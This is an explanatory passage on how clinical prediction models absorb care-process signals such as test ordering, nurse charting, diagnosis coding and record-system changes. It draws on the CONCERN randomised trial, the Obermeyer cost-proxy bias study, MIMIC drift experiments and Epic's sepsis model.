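Researchers might use the recorded value instead of the true level, because filling every gap with −1 leaves no missing values. But the recorded value then also encodes whether a doctor ordered the test. *Partial information decomposition*, a method that divides the information two variables provide about an outcome into shared and unique parts, will therefore always classify everything the ordering decision reveals about the outcome as shared with the value, even if the measured lactate levels predict nothing and all the accuracy comes from the doctor's suspicion.

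Other ways of handling missing results don't solve the problem. If the analysis includes only tested patients, the ordering decision never varies, so the analysis can't measure its contribution. If the modeller fills the gaps with normal values, the information that the filled column carries about ordering depends on the filling rule. An indicator for missing results can still be a good predictor, but a researcher can't use the model's accuracy to claim that it has learned physiology.

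### What a comparison between hospitals can show

A natural next step is to compare hospitals, because biology should be the same everywhere while ordering habits differ. If a model's summary of the record has the same relation to the outcome at every hospital, that relation would seem to be biological. Shahin and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this argument.

- *Biological invariance*: patients in the same true physical state have the same chance of the outcome at every hospital.
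- *Exclusion*: among patients in the same true state at the same hospital, neither the ordering of a test nor the model's summary has any further bearing on the outcome. This fails if a result leads to a treatment that changes the patient's prospects.
- *Sufficiency*: patients with the same summary have the same mix of true states at every hospital.

If all three assumptions hold, the summary is a stable feature, and a researcher can test whether it is stable. If it isn't stable, at least one assumption is false, but the researcher can't tell from the data which one. The paper's worked example, mentioned earlier, shows why.

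Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, affects 300 patients at A and 700 at B. At both hospitals, a lactate-based model flags 90% of patients with sepsis and mistakenly flags 10% of those without it. The death rates are also the same at both, with 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it dying within 30 days.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
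|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 270/340 = 27/34 = 79.4% | 630/660 = 21/22 = 95.5% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 216 + 14 = 230 | 504 + 6 = 510 |
| Death rate, flagged | 230/340 = 67.6% | 510/660 = 77.3% |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 24 + 126 = 150 | 56 + 54 = 110 |
| Death rate, unflagged | 150/660 = 22.7% | 110/340 = 32.4% |

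Flagged patients die more often at B by 9.6 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the mix of patients behind the flag:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (21/22 − 27/34) = 0.6 × 0.160 = 0.096.

It would disappear if sepsis were equally common at both hospitals, if every flagged patient had sepsis, or if sepsis had no effect on mortality.

Suppose instead that the flag is perfect. Then 340 patients at A and 660 at B have sepsis, and 67.6% of those at A die compared with 77.3% at B, perhaps because A treats sepsis better. The other patients also do better at A, where 22.7% die compared with 32.4% at B. This account produces the same numbers of flagged and unflagged deaths as the first. But for a patient with sepsis who could go to either hospital, the risk of death is the same at both under the first account and 9.6 percentage points higher at B under the second. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital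 would usually be enough to detect the gap in death rates, but collecting data on more patients would not reveal its cause.

Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove that the biology is the same either. Suppose that half of the flagged patients at each hospital carry an unrecorded trait. At hospital A, 70% of those with the trait die and 50% of those without it, while at hospital B the figures are reversed. Both hospitals record a death rate of 60% among flagged patients, although the disease behaves differently at each. Such exact cancellation is unlikely, so the paper accepts that shared biology is the more plausible explanation when hospitals agree. Repeated agreement across many hospitals and tests supports the three assumptions together but can't prove any one of them.

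This limit is less serious for someone who only wants accurate predictions, because an external test still measures how well the model works at a new hospital, regardless of why it works. The limit matters when a researcher wants to conclude that a model has captured biology and will therefore keep working after the hospital changes its ordering habits.

### Measurements that settle the question

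Knowing how often the flag is wrong would limit how much of the gap a difference in patient mix could explain. If the flag were wrong for 2% of patients, patient mix could explain a gap of at most 2.9 points. The maximum rises to 7.5 points at an error rate of 5% and to 16 points at 10%. The observed gap of 9.6 points is compatible with identical biology only if the flag is wrong for at least 6.3% of patients. Doctors could estimate the error rate by reviewing a sample of charts. Including the unflagged patients makes the condition stricter, since in this model identical biology fits all four death rates only if the error rate is exactly 10%.

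When every patient gets a test, the result no longer reflects a decision to order it. Many hospitals already do this with basic blood counts. But routine testing doesn't remove the difference in patient mix, so it isn't generally enough by itself, though Shahin and colleagues prove that it is in two situations.

If a test measures everything about the patient's physical state that affects the outcome, and works the same way at every hospital, researchers can compare outcomes among patients with the same result. Few tests are likely to be that complete.

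In the other, every patient gets two imperfect tests whose errors are independent of each other and of the outcome. Each test must be better than guessing and equally accurate at both hospitals, the condition must be either present or absent, and its frequency must differ between the hospitals. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of these combinations add up to 1, so each hospital provides three independent numbers. These six numbers are enough to find the six unknowns: how common the condition is at each hospital, and each test's error rates among ill and well patients.

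If the flag in the example is one of the two tests, this reveals that it is wrong for 10% of patients and that 300 patients at A have sepsis. Writing m for the death rate with sepsis and n for the rate without it, the deaths at A give

270m + 70n = 230 and 30m + 630n = 150.

The only solution is m = 0.8 and n = 0.2. The equations for B give the same answer, so the disease behaves identically at the two hospitals. The difference in patient mix caused the ambiguity, but it also makes this solution possible. The data can't confirm that the tests' errors are independent, but laboratory scientists can often judge that from how the tests work. Hospitals could also learn more by deliberately changing ordering rules, for example by introducing a new guideline at randomly chosen times on different wards.

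### When a missing test means poor access to care

Predicting from absent tests can be unfair, because a patient may lack a test for reasons other than good health. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three such reasons. A patient may live far from a hospital or lack insurance. Guidelines may recommend a test mainly for the groups that researchers have studied, such as men in the case of heart disease. A doctor may also be less likely to look for a disease in groups where they expect it less. In each case, a model that treats a missing test as a sign of good health will underestimate the patient's risk.

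Replacing missing results with estimates doesn't reliably solve this. The average for the patient's own group, a commonly suggested estimate, can be misleading. If only the healthier members of a disadvantaged group can get tested, that average will make the untested members look healthier than they are, and the average for all patients might be closer to the truth. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the better choice depends on why the tests are missing, which can't be determined from the data. In their experiments, two methods with similar overall accuracy could favour opposite groups.

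Measured differences in testing between patient groups are often small, and the same group isn't always tested more. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing*, matched Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals by age, sex, complaint and urgency. White patients were about 2 percentage points more likely to get a complete blood count and just under 1 point more likely to get a blood culture, which detects infection in the blood. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, found few differences in lactate testing among 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis, though Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day.

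These results are evidence against the claim that hospitals always test disadvantaged patients less. But both studies cover only people who reached a hospital. Chang and colleagues also point out that developers often label untested patients as healthy when training a model. If doctors order fewer cultures for one group and so miss more of its infections, the model will learn that the group has fewer infections.

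In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the best-known case of this kind, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and the health systems treated predicted cost as a proxy for need. Patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically.

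The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. At the score needed to qualify, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions (4.8 on average, against 3.8). Eliminating this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The reasons probably include barriers to getting care and lower trust in it.

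Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the remedy is to predict a different outcome. They trained new models on the same kinds of claims data, without race, and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Replacing cost with a combination of cost and health then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

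This is good evidence that data shaped by unequal care can support a much fairer prediction if developers choose the outcome well, but weaker evidence that changing the outcome is always enough. A chronic condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it, so the new outcome probably still understates illness in people who rarely see a doctor. In the infection models that Chang's team describes, the outcome itself is faulty, and correcting it would require blood cultures from some of the patients doctors chose not to test.

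## Nurses' charting patterns as a warning of deterioration

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on that patient more often and write more down, sometimes before the vital signs become abnormal. A warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) uses this pattern to predict which patients will deteriorate. Its developers ran a randomised trial and counted deaths, which makes it the strongest test so far of deliberately using a pattern in how care is delivered as a predictor.

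### How worry shows in the record

Nurses in US hospitals enter about one item a minute in *flowsheets*, the tables that hold vital signs and other routine observations. Hospitals require some of these entries and leave others to the nurse. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, the project's home page, describes an early study of 15,000 ward patients and 145 patients who had a cardiac arrest. Over 48 hours, those who died had on average 6 to 10 more vital-sign entries than survivors, and about one more optional comment. But in another early study, of 201 cardiac-arrest patients, those whose vital signs were charted in intensive care more often than the required once an hour were more likely to survive. Frequent charting can be linked to worse survival in one setting and better survival in another, so a model needs data on where the patient is.

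*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) sets out the framework behind CONCERN, which treats clinicians' behaviour as a sign of their expert judgement. The developers first look for patterns in how clinicians use the record system. With help from practising nurses, they interpret each pattern as evidence of what a clinician knew or decided. Then they test whether it predicts the patient's outcome.

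The 2021 version of the model counted how often nurses took each of 15 kinds of action over the previous 12 hours. These included measuring each of five vital signs, adding a comment to a measurement, giving an as-needed medicine, and withholding a scheduled one. The model used how often nurses recorded a heart rate, not the rate itself. Another 21 features, such as a mention of chest pain, came from the text of nursing notes, and four described the time, including the hour and the day of the week.

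As with laboratory tests, an action can be informative even when the measured value is normal. If a patient's blood oxygen starts to fall, the nurse may turn up the oxygen supply until the reading is normal again. A score based on the reading could miss the problem, but nurses often add a comment to alert the doctor. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who withholds metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 instead of the usual 90.

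CONCERN's developers accept that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk. They aim to inform the doctors, who rarely look at flowsheet comments.

### Separating concern from routine

Most charting is routine, so the developers needed a way to recognise the entries that nurses chose to make. They mainly compared charting with the unit's own policy. If the policy requires vital signs every six hours and a nurse takes them every two, the nurse has chosen to make the extra checks. The developers also used past records to find when nurses usually take each measurement, and they counted actions at common and uncommon times separately, which doubled the 15 features to 30. Nurses explained other differences between routine and chosen entries. For example, breathing rate is the only vital sign that staff measure by hand in patients who aren't on a ventilator, so recording it takes deliberate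 effort.

These steps don't remove every local habit. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell an expert's action from a beginner's, and that policies and software settings vary even within one institution. The two health systems that supplied their data had about 5,600 and 1,000 data points per patient, a difference the team attributes to different record systems.

The trial's model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each one corrects errors left by those before it. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* that they developed it using 217,166 admissions to the two health systems between 2015 and 2019. They trained it at one system, where its AUC averaged 0.95 in cross-validation, and validated it at the other. The model predicted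 whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours, defined as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, transfer to intensive care or an emergency call to the rapid-response team. Nurses' concern is a common reason for calling that team, so the model partly predicts nurses' later decisions from their earlier ones, and a high AUC is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can predict a patient's decline.

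The developers' claim that CONCERN gives warning 42 hours earlier than other scores comes from a comparison with MEWS and NEWS, two widely used scores based on vital signs. For a score x and a time h, the team calculated

L(x, h) = P(x | event h hours later) / P(x | no event h hours later).

A high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event had about the same ratio as a high MEWS or NEWS score six hours before one, so CONCERN provided about equally strong evidence 42 hours earlier. This doesn't mean that every patient gets an alert 42 hours sooner.

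### A randomised trial in 74 hospital units

The trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, took place in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. The researchers randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to receive the score, while another 37 continued as usual. In the first group, doctors and nurses saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. The software updated the icon every hour, and staff could click on it to see the reasons for its colour. Each health system ran the trial for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

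| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |

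The ratios for the first four outcomes are *hazard ratios*, which compare the risk of an event at any given moment. The ratio for death means the risk of dying was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. In absolute terms, by NEJM Journal Watch's calculation, mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The trial report describes stays as 11.2% shorter, but its ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%.

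By chance, the usual-care group had more intensive care units (12 against 9), and its patients had somewhat more chronic illness. This probably explains little of the result, because adjusting for such differences changed the hazard ratio for death only from 0.636 to 0.644.

Columbia University summarises a later analysis of the trial that found a larger reduction in mortality among patients whose main language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419. A charting-based score could instead have worked less well for these patients, because nurses may chart differently for patients who don't share their language.

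The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it can't show that charting patterns work better than a score based on vital signs. Results for those scores are mixed. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores*, for example, evaluated a digital system for recording vital signs and found no significant effect on time to death (hazard ratio 0.96, interval 0.68 to 1.36).

The way the researchers counted deaths could also make the reduction in deaths look larger than it was. Their analysis followed each patient only to the first event, and the counts for death, sepsis, cardiac arrest, transfer and discharge alive add up exactly to the number of stays in each group. A patient who went to intensive care and died there therefore appears to count as a transfer and not as a death, and transfers were more common with CONCERN.

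### Were the extra transfers a harm?

Rossetti and colleagues attribute the lives CONCERN saved to a 24.9% rise in unplanned transfers to intensive care, because patients who get there early are easier to treat. Such a rise would count against most warning systems, since intensive care is expensive and often unpleasant, and beds are scarce. To support their explanation, they cite *ICU transfer delay and outcome* (Churpek, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2016), which studied 3,789 patients whose risk score had become critical before they were transferred. Of those who waited more than six hours, 33.2% died, compared with 24.5% of those who went sooner. This was not a randomised comparison, and the patients who waited may have differed in other ways.

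The extra transfers probably explain at most part of the reduction in deaths. The trial's adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than the CONCERN group would have had under usual care. The extra transfers could explain the whole reduction only if nearly every one saved a life, which is implausible. Staff may also have sped up transfers that would have happened anyway, or treated more patients successfully on the ward.

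The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the counting rule could matter. If 25% to 33% of the 100 extra patients died in intensive care, as in Churpek's study, the count would omit 25 to 33 deaths. Including them would remove a quarter to a third of the apparent benefit. Comparing all deaths in hospital, regardless of what happened first, would avoid the problem.

In *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues followed 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer and found lower mortality among patients who came from CONCERN wards. This is weaker evidence for the system than it appears, because the score can lower mortality after transfer just by changing who is transferred. Suppose that 25 of 100 transferred patients die, and the score then leads staff to transfer 25 more who would have recovered on the ward. Mortality after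 transfer falls from 25% to 20%, but the same number of patients die.

Some of the extra transfers were probably unnecessary. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason*, the nurse and researcher praises the trial but asks whether each early rescue "was ever going to be needed". The trial's results can't show this for individual patients. But with fewer deaths and shorter stays overall, the extra transfers look more like a burden on hospitals than a harm to patients. They could still limit where CONCERN works. In a commentary for clinicians, Peter Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system, since an alert is less useful if there is no bed for the patient.

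### When alerts change the records

A warning system that uses staff behaviour as its input can change that behaviour. After a red icon appears, nurses may check the patient more often, and the extra entries can keep the icon red even if nobody has noticed anything new. After a green icon appears, they may watch the patient less closely. The trial's protocol, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists the risk that clinicians will overlook patients with green icons. A nurse who knows how the score works could also chart more to get a doctor's attention.

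Alerts also change the outcomes used to train later versions of the model. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with a certain charting pattern would deteriorate, and that staff who see a red icon prevent 10 of those cases. A model retrained on the new records would estimate the risk at 10% and might downgrade later patients with the same pattern to yellow. If staff then respond less, deterioration will become more common again. To estimate the risk without alerts, developers need some records from units where the software calculates the score but doesn't display it. The protocol includes a "silent" phase of this kind.

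The developers thought charting might change in response to the score, so they planned to release a new version every three months. According to Rossetti, an interim check at the first health system found no need for an update, and both health systems used the same version throughout. This is reassuring about the first year, and the mortality results include the effect of any feedback that occurred during the trial. Neither the check nor the mortality results cover later years, when staff will know the score better and hospitals may want to retrain the model on records it has influenced.

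### New charting rules and automatic notes

Extra charting is informative only relative to what the hospital requires. Suppose a ward requires four sets of vital signs a day, and nurses take 12 when they are worried about a patient. If a new rule then requires 12 for everyone, a model that still treats 12 as a sign of concern will flag the whole ward. Subtracting the new requirement from the count would prevent the false alarms but wouldn't restore the lost information, because worried nurses may see no reason to go beyond 12.

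Such changes are common, according to *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which lists 12 things that developers shouldn't assume about nurses' records. Some US health systems ask nurses to chart only abnormal findings, while others require them to chart each normal finding too. Software settings can change monthly. A gap in the record may mean only that the nurse was helping to resuscitate someone else, so patients on a short-staffed ward could seem to cause nurses less concern than they do.

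Automation may be a larger threat. Monitors increasingly send vital signs straight to the record, and some hospitals use software that extracts data from bedside conversations. An optional note is informative largely because a busy nurse has to take time to write it. If software writes one for every patient, the existence of a note will no longer indicate that a nurse is concerned, although its content still might. In 2021 the developers expected nurses to respond to automatic measurements by adding more comments, and said they would adapt the model. Their expectation is plausible, but an adapted model would need its own evaluation.

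The trial provides some evidence that charting patterns can remain predictive when conditions change. The developers trained the model on records from 2015 to 2019, and it was in use from 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted hospitals and many were short of staff. But they didn't compare its accuracy before and after any particular change in staffing or charting rules. CONCERN also checks whether the volume of each kind of data matches past volumes, and emails the team if it doesn't. This should detect a new rule that triples the number of entries, but not a change in why nurses make entries if the number stays the same.

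Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by asking nurses directly how worried they are. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple worry score entered by nurses predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The score's meaning depends less on charting rules, but it gives nurses one more thing to record, which CONCERN's developers wanted to avoid.

Neither approach will reliably find a patient whom nobody is worried about. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* used the messages hospital staff send one another about patients to predict deterioration. In 645 (12.6%) of the 5,114 hospital stays in which the patient deteriorated, staff had sent no message about the patient in the preceding 24 hours.

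### Replications and new hospitals

The largest replication so far tested the general approach, not CONCERN itself. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration*, built a new logistic regression model from charting patterns in a public dataset covering 208 US hospitals. Its *precision* (the share of alerts that are correct), averaged over alert thresholds, was 0.10, close to the 0.093 in an earlier study. When they trained the model on some of the hospitals and tested it on the others without retraining, it reached at least 0.10 at 94% of the test hospitals.

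This is good evidence that charting patterns contain a signal at many hospitals. The 94% is harder to interpret, because average precision rises with the frequency of deterioration, so a hospital with sicker patients can pass the threshold even if the model ranks its patients no better than it does elsewhere. Some hospitals fell short, and Wan and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own data, and possibly adjust it, before use.

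Columbia University describes a CONCERN toolkit for new hospitals, with planned components for recalibrating the model and reducing bias. It also describes a study of CONCERN at five health systems that runs until January 2027. The developers are also adapting the model for emergency departments and children's wards. At a rural hospital, the score agreed with expert reviews of the records for 97% of 265 patients. But agreement is easy to achieve if most patients are at low risk, and it doesn't show that the alerts changed anyone's outcome. The project's list of publications includes no randomised trial at a new health system, so the evidence that the alerts save lives still comes from the original two health systems.

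## Diagnosis codes and record systems that changed

CONCERN's developers could only guess how new charting rules would affect their model, but researchers have measured the effects of changes in diagnosis codes and record software. Model performance fell most when a hospital replaced its software and the same measurements got new names.

### From an illness to a code

In a US hospital, a clinician writes a diagnosis in the notes. After the patient leaves, a professional coder reads the notes and translates them into codes from the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). US coding rules don't let the coder infer a diagnosis from a test result. If a child's potassium is dangerously high but no clinician has noted that it matters, the record will contain the result but no code for it. The hospital sends the codes to an insurer, whose payment often depends on them, so the hospital has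 a reason to ask its clinicians for fuller notes.

Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, measured how much the outcome of this process can differ between hospitals with similar patients. They compared 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 to Stanford's children's hospital in California, all between 2018 and 2022. The median age was 6 at both. For seven conditions that a blood test can establish, the team checked how many admissions had an abnormal result and how many had a matching code. These are the figures for five of them, using the same cut-off for a mildly abnormal result at both hospitals:

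| Condition | Abnormal result, Toronto | Abnormal result, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 5.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Anaemia | 35.8% | 46.4% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Low platelets | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Low neutrophils | 8.2% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Across the seven conditions, the odds of a code were 2.2 to 18.4 times as high at Stanford as at Toronto, while the odds of a mildly abnormal result were 0.9 to 2.6 times as high. Even severe cases went uncoded at Toronto. Platelets were severely low in 2,328 admissions there, but only 192 admissions had a code for low platelets, so at most 8% of the severe cases were coded.

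Suppose a developer trains a model at Stanford to predict which children will get the low-platelet code. If the model is well calibrated there and Toronto's patients have similar input data, it will predict the code about 27 times as often as Toronto's coders assign it. An evaluator in Toronto who treated the codes as correct would call the model useless, even if it was good at finding children with low platelets.

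The ward can matter as well as the hospital. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results also tended to have more diagnosis codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.36.

Laboratory results are a better standard than codes, but they also reflect local practice. Toronto ran fewer tests per day than Stanford, and the two hospitals had different normal ranges for potassium and platelets. When Guo and colleagues used each hospital's own range, high potassium was more common in Toronto (9.2% against 6.5%), but when they used a shared cut-off, it was more common at Stanford. Converting results into "high" and "normal" by each hospital's own range before training therefore adds a site-specific artefact that the raw numbers didn't have.

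The study doesn't establish why the coding differed. Guo and colleagues mention national differences in coding practice as a possible reason. They also had to search for the codes in two databases with different structures, so part of the gap may come from how each hospital stores its data.

### A new record system in Boston

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record software, CareVue, with MetaVision. Records from both systems are in MIMIC-III, a public database that many researchers use to build medical models. MetaVision gave measurements new item numbers, so heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that identifies measurements by item number therefore treats heart rate as missing after the change and item 220045 as a new variable.

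Gong and colleagues (2017) tested a way to transfer models between record systems. *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks*, a thesis by team member Naumann (2018), describes the method in detail. The team counted how often staff recorded each item in the first 24 hours of a patient's stay, ignoring the values. A logistic regression combined these counts with a standard severity score to predict death in hospital or a stay of more than 11.3 days. The team trained models on patients from one record system and tested them on patients from the other. The mortality task used 18,244 patients from CareVue and 12,701 from MetaVision.

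One model used every item number in the training data. Another used only the numbers that occur in both systems, which include those of many laboratory tests and prescriptions. For a third model, software used the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies, to find the medical concepts in each item's written description. The description "ankle brachial index left", for example, yields the concepts "ankle brachial index" and "left". The team then added up the counts of all items that shared a concept.

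Models trained on the old system and tested on the new one had these AUCs for long stays, when the team left a gap of 24 hours between the data and the outcome:

| Input | AUC on the new system |
|---|---|
| All item numbers | 0.70 |
| Item numbers found in both systems | 0.74 |
| Medical concepts | 0.77 |

Discarding the items found only in the old system improved the result, even though it left less information to train on. Those items never appear in the new records, so any weight a model has given them is of no use there. A model trained without them has to rely on items that appear in both systems. Translating items into concepts also helped with predicting death, though the gain in AUC could be as small as 0.01. For models trained and tested on the same system, translation lowered the AUC by no more than 0.008.

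### Following the losses year by year

MIMIC-III hides the dates of care to protect patients' privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to use the real years, so they could train models on earlier years and test them on later ones, as a hospital would. They used 181 laboratory tests and vital signs from the first day of 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die there and whether the stay would last more than three days.

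They compared raw item numbers with *clinical aggregates*, for which experts had sorted the 181 items into 68 groups by hand. One group contained both heart-rate items, and another combined glucose measurements from finger pricks, serum and whole blood. The table gives the results for predicting death with four kinds of model. The last two, LSTM and GRU-D, are neural networks for data that arrive over time. The drop is the largest fall in AUC from the first test year, 2003, to any later one.

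| Model | Average AUC, raw items | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Performance with raw items fell sharply in 2008. For long stays, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with grouped items.

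Nestor and colleagues retrained these models every year on all earlier records, but most still didn't recover quickly. At first the training data contained almost nothing from the new system, and old records outnumbered new ones for years afterwards. Only GRU-D, which has a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover, after about two years of new data.

A conventional test would have hidden most of the problem. When the team shuffled the years, so that both systems appeared in the training and test data, the random forest's AUC on raw items was 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 on future years. With grouped items, it was 0.86 on shuffled years and averaged 0.85 on future years.

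Grouping works because an item number identifies both the quantity staff measured and the software they used, and only the quantity relates to the patient. The raw inputs also included whether staff had measured each item in a given hour and the time since the last measurement. After the switch, these inputs would show no heart rates recorded under the old item number for any patient. The heart-rate group continues to receive values from whichever system is in use.

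Grouping fixes mismatched definitions, one of the six sources of failure that Lasko and colleagues list. It wouldn't fix a change in whom staff choose to measure, because the grouped data still show the model who was measured. Grouping also discards distinctions that may matter, such as whether a glucose reading came from a finger prick or a laboratory, and a hospital with different software would need to redo Nestor's groups.

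Automatic grouping worked less well here than in Gong's experiment. Nestor and colleagues used a similar method to find concepts in the item descriptions. It helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM didn't recover. The two results are compatible, since Gong's team used only logistic regression. Gong's team also kept laboratory and prescription items that had the same numbers in both systems, which probably made the change less harmful to performance.

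Both outcomes may be unusually easy to predict. Nestor and colleagues found that a year of grouped data was nearly enough to reach their best performance. Partly for this reason, D'Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, excluded both outcomes from their experiments on the Boston data. They found that drift over time could also cause important losses in other models, depending on the model.

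### The move from ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth version of the ICD to the tenth, which raised the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025), Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues studied the effect in MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. They trained models for each year to predict death in hospital from demographic data, diagnosis codes and procedure codes, then tested each model on all 12 years.

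The team had already sorted both versions' codes into shared chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, but the models still generally did best when the training and test years were both before the change or both after it. When ICD-10 arrived, some chapters shrank, including cardiovascular procedures, and others grew, including imaging. The relation between some chapters and death also changed, while the overall death rate stayed stable.

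Grouping probably worked less well here than for Nestor's team because the groups were less exact. Items 211 and 220045 both record heart rate, but an ICD-9 chapter and its nearest ICD-10 chapter don't contain quite the same conditions and procedures. A mapping between them also can't correct for coders who use the new system differently.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues also asked whether a hospital could detect problems from the data alone, before any model fails. They estimated the distribution of the inputs in each year and measured how much every pair of years differed. They then mapped the years so that similar ones lay close together, and a clustering method divided them into two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. They did the same with the models' results. For a random forest's *recall*, the share of deaths it predicted, the groups were 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two groupings differ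 only in where they place 2014, and so close a match was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

This is weak evidence of early warning. The researchers analysed all 12 years together, after the fact, and did not test whether a warning would have come before accuracy fell. The statistical test also treats the years as independent, so any two quantities that each changed once, at around the same time, would pass it. In addition, the database gives only a three-year range for each admission, and the assigned year can be wrong by one. The team got the same main result using the ranges, but that leaves even fewer points to compare.

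The models could not have helped a doctor, because they used diagnosis codes from the same admission whose outcome they predicted. Ramadan and colleagues documented this leak. The models are still useful for measuring how much a coding change can disturb a model.

The method needs no trained model, and it can detect changes in the inputs without data on outcomes. A hospital could run it every month at little cost to check whether its records had changed, but somebody would then have to find out whether any change mattered.

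### Epic's sepsis model and its billing-code label

Coding habits can also affect the label that a model learns to predict. The best-known case is the sepsis model from Epic, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis.

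A model trained on billing codes for sepsis learns to predict who will be billed for sepsis. If coders at a hospital rarely use the code for mild cases, the model learns to treat mild sepsis as no sepsis. A billing code also doesn't record the hour the illness began, which a warning system needs in order to learn what patients look like beforehand.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis that required clinical evidence and not just a code, and found an AUC of 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise and not the one that is clinically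 meaningful". Both sets of figures can be correct because they are based on different definitions of sepsis.

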